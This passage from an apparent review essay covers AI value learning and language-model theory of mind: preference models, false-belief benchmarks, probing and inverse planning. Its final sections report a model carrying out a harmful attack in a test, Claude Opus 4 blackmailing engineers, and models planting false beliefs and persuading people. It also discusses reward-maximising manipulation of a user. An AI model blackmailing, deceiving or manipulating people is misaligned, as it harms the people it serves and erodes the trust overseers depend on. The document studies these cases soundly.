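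| Earlier grouping method, with a fixed set of comparisons | 91.5% | 77.1% | 62.8% |
| Existing method that doesn't learn groups | 92.2% | 89.0% | 64.9% |
| New method | 96.8% | 90.8% | 74.8% |

The new method did best on all three measures. The earlier method also learned to act very badly in both settings, so the comparisons people made during training seem to have been important. The new method predicted over 90% of car users' overall preferences but still misjudged comfort about a quarter of the time, so a model can predict people's preferences well without accurately capturing the values behind them.

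Both papers assume that people roughly agree on what each value means. This may be reasonable in medicine, where professionals share definitions of values such as patient autonomy. But some people think fairness means an equal workload, while others think it means a balance of give and take. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption may fail in multicultural societies.

### Narrow and ambitious value learning

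How much a machine needs to learn depends on its purpose. Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who introduced RLHF, described two extremes in *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning* (2015). In narrow value learning, a machine learns what someone is trying to do at the moment, such as schedule an appointment. In ambitious value learning, it learns what they want in the very long term, well enough to keep pursuing their goals after they die. It might then take steps the person would never have considered.

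Much early theory addressed the ambitious version. Daniel Dewey proposed in 2011 that an agent could consider many possible utility functions, each of which scores whole courses of events. The agent would weight each function by its probability and choose the action with the highest expected score. Nate Soares later called the general challenge the value learning problem.

Rohin Shah examined ambitious value learning in a sequence of posts titled *Value Learning*. In *What is ambitious value learning?* (2018), he imagined a machine with unlimited computing power and data, which could even put people in simulated worlds with false memories to see what they would do. Shah still thought ambitious value learning was difficult and probably the wrong aim. To do better than people, a machine must know which of their actions are mistakes, and Mindermann and Armstrong had shown that behaviour alone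 can't reveal this.

Readers of the post also objected that someone with different memories might have different values, so the simulations might not reveal a single consistent set. One suggestion was to learn first how people want to live while they work out what they value, and then to learn the rest only from lives like that. Shah replied that this assumes people aren't mistaken about how they want their lives to go. He thought this assumption was better than most but could still be wrong.

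Narrow value learning avoids much of this. A machine that books Miriam's vaccination can do little harm by misjudging what she thinks about tigers. But it still needs to know some things beyond the task, for example that she wouldn't want an appointment during her daughter's school play. There is also no sharp boundary between narrow and ambitious value learning. In *What is narrow value learning?* (2019), Shah noted that under his definitions, the most general form of narrow value learning amounts to ambitious value learning plus a practical way of achieving it.

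### Choices without a common scale

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think a single reward function is adequate for limited tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, because people are usually willing to trade cost against quality or time against comfort. They object to using one to represent everything a person cares about, since some values may not be measurable on a common scale.

Their example is a choice between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. Someone might think neither option is better without thinking they are equally good. If the options were exactly equal, an extra hundred dollars for moving should settle the choice, but many people would find it just as hard. A reward function can't represent this because it gives each option a number, and one number is always higher than,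 lower than or equal to another.

A machine could use ranges instead. If staying is worth between 4 and 9 and moving between 5 and 8, the ranges overlap and the machine has no grounds for ranking the two options. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also suggest modelling decisions in three stages: a person judges the options by each value separately, combines these judgements as far as possible, and then decides. The second stage may leave some options unranked. The weighted sums of Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues always produce a total, so they can't leave options unranked.

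When people in this position eventually choose, the choice may reveal what they preferred all along, if they only needed more time to think. But people can also choose because they have to, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments that found incomplete preferences. They think a good assistant would help the person make an informed choice without pretending to know which option is better. This works only if the machine can leave the decision to the person. A machine that has to act at once on behalf of an unconscious patient still needs some way to decide.

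### Wants that rest on false beliefs

De Font-Reaulx asks what a machine should do for someone who smokes only because they wrongly believe that smoking has little effect on their health. Suppose the pleasure of smoking is worth 2 and a serious illness is worth −100. The smoker believes that smoking raises the risk of illness from 10% to 11%, so by the Impact formula its value to them is 2 − 1 = 1. If the true increase is from 10% to 25%, its value would be 2 − 15 = −13.

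A machine that satisfies the smoker's current preference buys the cigarettes, while one that acts on the preference they would have if they knew the facts refuses to buy them. In the anchovy example, the second policy seems obviously right, because Ben would be glad to get the tuna he thought he was buying. But the smoker may resent the refusal, and the machine could be wrong about the risk or about how much they enjoy smoking. De Font-Reaulx leaves open which policy the machine should follow.

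Telling the smoker about the risk is often better than either policy, because it corrects the belief and leaves the decision with them. This works less well when people disagree about whether a belief is true. Suppose someone fasts because they believe God requires it, and the machine's designers don't believe in God. If the machine acted on the preferences this person would have with the designers' beliefs, it would bring them food. Few people would call that helping, so a machine that follows "informed preferences" needs a limit on which beliefs it may treat as errors.

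### Values that change

Correcting a belief can change what Miriam thinks of a vaccine without changing how much she minds flu. But sometimes people's basic values change, and then it is unclear which values a machine should serve. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem by letting the reward function depend on a person's state of mind, which the machine's actions can alter.

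In one example, a system can show a man conspiracy theories. As he is now, he would give this a reward of −100, but once he believed the theories he would give it +100. Suppose doing nothing earns 0. Over three steps, showing him the theories earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so a system that maximises his reward as he experiences it will turn him into a conspiracy theorist, and by the end he will approve of what it did.

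The system could instead judge everything by his original preferences. That would protect him, but if he already believed the theories when the system started, it would try to keep him believing them and to persuade him again if he stopped. Relying on original preferences can also make people miserable. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate a poet's life. A system that followed his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

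Carroll and colleagues compared eight standards of this kind, including a person's preferences at the end of the process and the ones they would have developed without the machine. Each standard either rewarded undesirable influence in some cases or ruled out too much. The most cautious standard allows the machine to act only if every version of the person, actual or possible, would consider the result at least as good as the machine doing nothing. In the conspiracy example, the machine could only do nothing. Many teachers and therapists would also fail this standard, since their work often involves changing what people want.

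Planning only one step ahead doesn't solve the problem either. It would protect the man from conspiracy theories, because the first step carries a penalty of 100, but it would encourage clickbait, which gets attention immediately and loses people's trust later.

Carroll and colleagues also point out that the same numbers can apply to influence that most people would welcome. A teenager who finds opera unbearable might love it after a few months of lessons. We therefore can't distinguish education from manipulation by the rewards alone. How the change came about is more informative, particularly whether the machine used true information or deception, but somebody still has to decide which methods are acceptable.

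The examples are deliberately simple and assume that the machine knows every version of a person's preferences and what would cause each one. Real machines would have to learn all this, and their uncertainty would make the problem harder. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people usually help friends in acceptable ways without a theory of whose preferences count.

### Social roles and disagreement

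Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that AI systems should follow standards suited to their social roles instead of trying to satisfy anyone's preferences as fully as possible. A driverless car should obey the rules of the road, and a general assistant should behave as a good assistant would. Such an assistant would admit uncertainty about what its user wants, avoid manipulating them, give them room to change and refuse to harm others. Some current training already resembles this, since raters in RLHF often judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless rather than whether they personally like it.

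An assistant of this kind still has to learn what its user believes, prefers and values, and the standards of its role determine how it uses that knowledge. Hard questions remain, because a rule like "don't manipulate people" is only useful if there is some agreement on what counts as manipulation. But these are questions about rules, which people can discuss in public, rather than about facts that a machine has to find in someone's mind.

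People will disagree about the rules too. The grouping algorithm could produce a separate policy for each kind of firefighter, but only one policy can direct the crew at a particular fire. Combining everyone's preferences is the traditional answer, and a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi gives it some support. Suppose that everyone's preferences, and the machine's, satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility, and that the machine prefers whatever everyone prefers. The machine must then maximise a weighted sum of people's utilities:

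U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Choosing them requires a way to measure how much one person gains or loses relative to another, which the comparisons in RLHF don't provide. People with incomplete preferences also violate the axioms.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues prefer standards that the people affected could agree to, and these standards would differ between systems. For example, most users might enjoy a chatbot that reproduces copyrighted stories, but the stories' writers could reasonably object, and a fair agreement might give them a veto.

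People may never agree. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that machines could follow rules that people *would* agree to, and that groups can use separate systems when one group's choices don't harm the others. The first reply is weaker, because predicting what people would agree to requires assumptions about what is fair, and people often disagree about those. Still, agreeing on rules is probably easier than agreeing on a complete ranking of outcomes. For example, two fire chiefs may never agree on how much risk to a firefighter is worth taking to save a stranger, but both may accept a rule that nobody enters a burning building alone.

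## What language models show about the need for dedicated structures

Nearly every method described so far gives a machine a part that represents what people believe or want, such as a list of possible beliefs, a reward function or a set of weights on values. Developers build large language models without such a part. They train the models to predict the next token in a vast amount of text, then train them further on judgements of their answers. If these models can still represent what people believe and want, the ability does not need dedicated structures. Researchers can also use them to test the claim that a system with this ability will act on human values.

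Language models might learn to track beliefs because text is full of people who act on them. A model will predict the next line of a detective story better if it keeps track of which characters know about the murder. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes the view that theory of mind is a by-product of large-scale language learning and of fine-tuning for other tasks. Since 2023, researchers have argued about whether models acquire this ability or only learn what false-belief stories look like.

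### False-belief tests, familiar and altered

In a study first posted in 2023 and published in 2024, the psychologist Michal Kosinski gave language models 40 false-belief tasks. Each task included versions in which a character's belief was true, and a model got credit only if it answered every version correctly. GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-old children do.

Tomer Ullman replied in 2023 by making small changes to such stories. In one, a bag of popcorn is labelled "chocolate", but the bag is transparent. GPT-3.5 still predicted that someone looking at the bag would believe the label. In 2024, Strachan and colleagues gave the same tests to people and models. GPT-4 did at least as well as people on false beliefs and indirect requests, but worse at recognising a faux pas. According to Cuzzolin, faux pas was the only test on which Llama 2 did better than people. People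 also sometimes fail altered versions of the classic stories, so one such failure doesn't show that a model has no theory of mind.

Newer models get nearly perfect scores on the classic theory of mind tests. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 3 mini. All four passed the Sally-Anne test, and all but Grok got full marks on a harder version about what one character thinks another believes. The models made no mistakes on stories about lies, jokes and misunderstandings, and only a few on sarcasm and double bluffs. In 2023, most models did worse than children aged 7 to 10 on some of these tests.

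These scores are hard to interpret because of contamination. Sally-Anne stories are common in training text, and some models' reasoning identified the stories as a classic false-belief test. So de Haan and colleagues wrote new stories based on Ullman's changes. The models handled most of them well, but nearly all the models failed two kinds. In one story, Adu puts a flower on top of a chest and leaves for school, and Lin moves it to a suitcase. The flower is in plain view, so Adu should see it when he returns. Claude answered that he would look on the chest, and no model earned any credit for stories of this kind. There were only 14 questions in all, and the story doesn't mention Adu looking around the room, but this is the same sort of mistake Ullman found in GPT-3.5.

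Other researchers generate thousands of new stories with a program called ExploreToM, which searches for combinations of events that are difficult for models. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) reports that accuracy on these stories fell to 9% for GPT-4o and 0% for Llama 3.1 70B. Because the program looks for failures, these figures don't measure how often the models would misread an ordinary story, but they do show that a model can score highly on familiar stories and still fail on many unfamiliar ones. For this reason, Burnell and colleagues want evaluators to keep their test questions private.

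It is less clear whether models do better when they reason at length before answering. Claude did better on the altered stories when it reasoned this way. But Gong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, found that reasoning gave no consistent advantage across three sets of questions. One set, HiToM, contains questions about beliefs nested up to four deep. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, answered 55% of the HiToM questions correctly, compared with 69% for DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason first. OpenAI's o3 scored 84% at its lowest level of effort and 69% at its highest.

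Some of these failures may be unfinished answers. Gong and colleagues limited models to 2,048 tokens wherever they could, or roughly 8,000 characters of English. DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers on HiToM were mostly between 8,000 and 10,000 characters long, so the limit may have cut many of them off.

### Knowing a belief and using it

The earlier example of Mary and the mouldy Pringles comes from *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), which tests whether models can use what they know about someone's mind. It has 1,147 two-sentence stories, each with three questions. For Mary's story, the model must answer whether she knows about the mould, whether she will pay for the crisps or report them, and, given that she paid, whether that was reasonable.

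Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would give a score of about 50%. The table shows results from the March 2026 version of the paper.

| Model | Does she know? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 36.5% | 7.6% | 29.1% |
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
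| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

People find these questions easy. Gu and colleagues kept a story only if three human annotators all agreed that the character wouldn't know the hidden fact and would act accordingly. GPT-5 almost always answers correctly that Mary doesn't know about the mould, yet it usually calls her unreasonable for buying the crisps. GPT-4o calls her unreasonable about 85% of the time, which is too far above 50% to come from guessing. These models seem to judge Mary using facts from the story that she doesn't know.

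GPT-4o made the same kind of mistake about a woman carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. It predicted that her neighbour would keep away and call animal control. When prompted to think step by step, it gave the neighbour's worry about safety as the reason, without explaining how the neighbour could know about the snake.

Both models did much better when the prompt included their own answer about what the character knew. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 67% to 97% for predicting the character's behaviour and from 25% to 84% for judging it. GPT-4o's scores rose to 83% and 42%. The models already had the information about the character's mind, but often failed to use it unless the prompt included it.

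The same gap appears in smaller models. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B recognised what characters knew 99.4% of the time but predicted their behaviour correctly only 28.9% of the time. A reminder raised its accuracy at predicting behaviour to 63.2%. Showing the model a similar question with its answer raised that accuracy to 66.0%, but lowered its accuracy at judging behaviour from 26.2% to 14.0%.

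The size of the gap depends heavily on how researchers run the test. Gu and colleagues tested the same Llama model on the same stories and got 88.1% for knowledge, 38.5% for behaviour and 54.6% for judgement. The discrepancy is even larger for GPT-3.5. *Jev-ToM* (Chung, Chan and colleagues, 2026), which covers parts of nine benchmarks, gives it an overall score of 55.2% on SimpleToM, more than twice the 24.4% that Gu and colleagues found. It also puts GPT-3.5 slightly ahead of GPT-5.6 Luna across all nine benchmarks, with 71.6% to 70.9%. This is not enough to conclude that OpenAI's models have made no progress since 2023. Comparing models within one study is safer than comparing them between studies, but even then the results can depend on the format of the answers.

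GPT-5 can sometimes keep its own knowledge separate from other people's. A 2007 study found that in false-belief stories, adults' knowledge of where an object really is can affect their predictions about where someone else will look for it. A paper in the workshop volume edited by Alon and colleagues reports that GPT-5's answers showed no such effect. So GPT-5 can set its own knowledge aside better than people can in a familiar kind of story, and still fail to do so for Mary. Hendrycks and colleagues gave this same model full marks for theory of mind.

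### Acting on what others believe

An assistant often has to act on what people believe without being asked about their beliefs. Several 2026 studies test this directly.

Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) reversed the Sally-Anne test in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*. They gave a model a list of beliefs that the characters should end up with, instead of asking it what Sally believes. The model could send characters in and out of rooms and move objects while they were watching or away. To make Sally wrong about her marble, for example, it had to let her see the marble in the basket, send her out and then move the marble. Harder goals involved one character's beliefs about another character's beliefs.

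Six models attempted 600 of these tasks. Forty people who had passed two simple screening tasks attempted 15 each in a click-and-drag version. GPT-5 succeeded about 80% of the time and was the only model to beat the human participants. Its results varied more than theirs between settings such as a hotel and a military base, although the underlying tasks were the same. Most of the stronger models were worse at bringing about beliefs than at answering questions about them, but GPT-5 was about equally good at both on these tasks.

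Models had more trouble in *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026), where several agents share a simulated house. Each can enter only some of the rooms, has private information and can send only a few messages. An agent might have to work out that its partner can't see that the fridge is open, and use one of its messages to tell it. Juneja and colleagues included only tasks that agents could complete when everyone had all the information, so the tasks aren't too difficult physically.

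On the harder half of the tasks, none of the seven models completed any task in all three attempts, though on average they correctly answered 45% of questions about what their partners knew. This gap resembles the one in SimpleToM, though the process for creating these tasks was designed to favour situations in which models fail to act correctly. On the standard half, the gap was sometimes reversed. Gemini Pro completed 39% of its attempts but answered only 28% of the questions correctly, while o3 completed 13% and answered 34% correctly. Saying what someone believes and acting on it are evidently different skills, and neither is always easier for models.

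In *Beyond Sally-Anne*, Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026) used a word game to try to avoid contamination. Two copies of a model each receive a profession and a list of four words, and both must choose the same word without communicating. A chef and a gardener might see "oven", "spade", "herbs" and "time". If both know both professions, "herbs" is the natural choice. If the chef knows the other player is a gardener, but the gardener knows nothing about the chef, both should choose "spade". If neither knows the other's profession, "time" is best because it is unrelated to either profession.

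Gemini 3.1 Pro made the expected choice almost every time in the first two situations. It did poorly in the third unless prompted to consider what the other player knew. Most of the other 13 models, many of them small, scored only 20% to 30% in the second situation, usually because the player with more information didn't account for the other having less. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote the word lists, which may have made its choices easier to coordinate, but that wouldn't explain how it adapted to what each player knew.

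Together, these results are strong evidence against the claim that modelling people requires dedicated structures. The best general models can track false beliefs, plan ways to create them and coordinate with someone who knows less than they do. Their mistakes matter, especially in an assistant that people rely on, but people also make mistakes about each other. One could still argue that only a designed component would make this ability reliable.

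### Belief representations inside models

A model could give the right answers without representing beliefs, so researchers have also looked inside models. One tool is a probe, a simple classifier used to test whether information can be read from the numbers in one part of a network. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) applied probes to a model that processes video and text. Probes on many of the model's attention heads, the components that move information between different parts of the input, accurately identified what a character believed.

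A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. To find that out, researchers have to change the model's internal activity and see whether its answers change. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) identified a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to a character believing something false. Pushing the activity in this direction made the model more accurate on false-belief questions and slightly less accurate when the character's belief was true, so the representation does affect the answers.

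Sahin and colleagues asked whether such representations are specifically about minds. They worked mainly with Qwen2.5-14B, a medium-sized open model, and pairs of stories that differed in one respect. In one pair, Alice watches an object being moved in the first story and looks away in the second. For each of the model's 1,920 attention heads, they copied the head's output from the first story into the model's processing of the second and recorded how much the answer shifted.

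Two groups of attention heads were mainly responsible for the model's answer. One group, about two thirds of the way through the network, detects whether Alice's belief is still true. A later group retrieves either the old location or the new one. Reversing the signal that separates false beliefs from true ones made the later heads switch their attention from one location to the other, and the model's preferred answer changed accordingly.

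They then replaced Alice's belief with things that have no mind, such as a photograph taken before the object moved or a variable in a Python program. If a programmer writes `b = a.copy()`, `b` keeps the old contents when `a` changes, as Alice's belief does when she isn't looking. If the programmer writes `b = a`, `b` changes too.

Mostly the same attention heads handled beliefs, photographs and code. A signal taken from the photograph stories changed the model's answers about beliefs as strongly as one taken from the belief stories. The belief signal transferred less well, with 68% of the photograph signal's effect on questions about photographs and 36% of the code signal's effect on questions about code. So the mechanism is largely shared, but Sahin and colleagues leave open the possibility that the model also has some parts specific to beliefs.

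The model therefore seems to pass a classic false-belief test mainly by detecting that a record is out of date. This might also explain the mistake about the flower. The story has the usual signs of an outdated record, since Adu leaves and the flower moves, but Adu's information is up to date again as soon as he walks in. Nobody has tested this explanation on the models that made the mistake.

Human brains may have a specialised system for reasoning about beliefs. Sahin and colleagues cite evidence that the right temporoparietal junction responds substantially more to false beliefs than to false photographs, although some studies dispute this. If people do have such a system and language models pass the same tests without one, then there is more than one way to pass them.

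### Whether a learned structure counts

A group of attention heads that tracks outdated beliefs isn't a dedicated structure by the definition used so far, because nobody designed it to represent mental states. Someone could object that it is one, built by training instead of an engineer. The distinction matters because the claim that machines need dedicated structures is meant as advice to the people who build them, and a structure that appears during ordinary training requires no action from them.

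A weaker claim is that any system that models people well must end up with some structure specialised for this, wherever it comes from. The experiments by Sahin and colleagues are evidence against this too, because the heads that track beliefs also track photographs and variables. But the experiments covered simple stories in two models of modest size, and a system that had to understand jealousy or embarrassment might need more specialised structure.

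The results with reminders suggest a different role for designed structure. In SimpleToM, a program that always asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet what a character knows, and then included the answer in the next question, would make the model much better at predicting behaviour. That program would be a very small dedicated structure. It would ensure that the model used its existing understanding of people, without adding to it.

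### Joining a language model to inverse planning

Some researchers have built larger structures around language models. Inverse planning needs a list of possible beliefs and desires, and a planner that can calculate how likely each action would be given those beliefs and desires. A language model can supply both the list and the planner.

An early example is the method that Jin and colleagues published in 2024 with MMToM-QA, a test about people looking for things at home. Cuzzolin describes it as a scalable form of Bayesian inverse planning. The questions use video, text or both, and ask which of two explanations of a person's behaviour is more likely. The method has three steps:

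1. Turn the video and text into a single list of facts about where things are and what the person has done.
2. For each explanation, have a language model estimate how likely each of the person's actions would be if that explanation were true.
3. Multiply these probabilities and choose the explanation with the higher total.

Suppose a woman opens a fridge with milk in plain view, closes it empty-handed and walks to a cupboard. The language model might estimate a 5% chance that she would close the fridge empty-handed if she wanted milk, and an 80% chance if she wanted crisps. It might estimate a 20% chance that she would then walk to the cupboard if she wanted milk, and a 50% chance if she wanted crisps. Multiplying the estimates gives 0.01 for milk and 0.4 for crisps, so if both aims were equally likely at first, she is 40 times as likely to want crisps. The language model replaces the planner,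 and the inverse-planning formula requires it to estimate the probability of every action under both explanations.

In Jin and colleagues' method, people decided in advance which variables to include. AutoToM, the 2025 system mentioned earlier, leaves that choice to the language model as well. The model proposes which mental states matter for a question, suggests possible values for them and estimates the probabilities. If the result is too uncertain, AutoToM adds another variable or considers earlier events. For example, it might start with only the woman's goal, then add her beliefs if her goal alone doesn't explain why she ignored the milk.

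Both systems did better than the plain language models their designers compared them with, and AutoToM also beat several reasoning models of early 2025. This may be partly for the same reason that reminders helped in SimpleToM. A system that has to predict what a person would do if she didn't know about the mould is unlikely to leave her ignorance out of the prediction.

Those comparisons are too old to show whether the advantage holds for the models of late 2026, but there are signs that it has shrunk. In results that de Haan and colleagues collected for four benchmarks, including a text version of MMToM-QA, reasoning models with no inverse planning generally did much better than plain models, although GPT-4o sometimes matched them. GPT-5 also needed no added structure to plan other characters' beliefs successfully.

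Saxena and colleagues more directly compare designed structure with general learning. They tested a different kind of structure, a symbolic tracker that records what each character believes, and also tested showing the model a few similar questions with answers. On Hi-ToM, the tracker raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 41% to 48%, while the examples raised it to 60%. On another benchmark, OpenToM, the tracker raised the score from 43% to 49% and the examples raised it to 56%. Larger models may benefit less from either method.

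Hybrids have other advantages that these scores don't measure. An inverse-planning system gives a probability for each explanation, and a person can check the estimates behind it. A carer could use them to find out why a robot concluded that a patient is looking for her medicine. But if the language model misjudges how people with a given belief would behave, the system can reach the wrong answer even when its calculation is correct.

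### Understanding people without acting on their values

Language models also show that a system can understand what people value without acting on it. In October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* that a model often judged an attack harmful when asked about it, yet carried out the attack in a test.

SimpleToM suggests one possible reason for such behaviour. A model may know something but not use it unless asked to, just as GPT-5 knows that Mary is unaware of the mould and still blames her. Alternatively, the model may take the harm into account and pursue its task anyway. A timely reminder might fix the first problem but not the second. Under either explanation, the model knows that the attack is wrong and still carries it out, so the claim that a system that understands people will act on their values is false.

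Sometimes a system uses its understanding of people to harm them. Blackmail works only on someone who has something to lose, so when Claude Opus 4 blackmailed engineers in Anthropic's test, it used information about what they wanted to keep secret. It seems unlikely that Anthropic's later training on ethical reasoning worked by teaching a model for the first time that people dislike blackmail. Developers can change how a model uses its understanding, but they have to do so deliberately.

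Slater and colleagues found that every model was better at creating true beliefs than false ones, and they call this a positive signal for alignment. The signal is weak, because creating a false belief usually takes more planning. A character must see some events and miss others, and the human participants found this harder too. The models weren't refusing to deceive, and GPT-5 succeeded at most of its false-belief tasks. A system with this skill could use it to keep a surprise party secret or to hide a fault from its owner.

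Models can also use whatever they understand about people to persuade them. Hackenburg and colleagues (June 2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions. It was also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations, so the effect went beyond what people said in a survey.

The result shows that AI can change what people think and do better than experts whose work depends on reading an audience, but not that the AI did so by modelling the people it talked to. An AI system can produce relevant facts and answer objections faster than any canvasser, which might persuade people even if everyone received much the same arguments. To test which explanation is right, researchers could give the same system accurate information about some listeners and misleading information about others. If modelling the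 listener matters, the system should persuade the first group more.

The study also doesn't show that the AI served the values of the people it persuaded. Some donors may have been glad to hear about a good cause, while others may have regretted giving. The amount raised is the same in both cases, so training a system to raise as much as possible would reward both equally.
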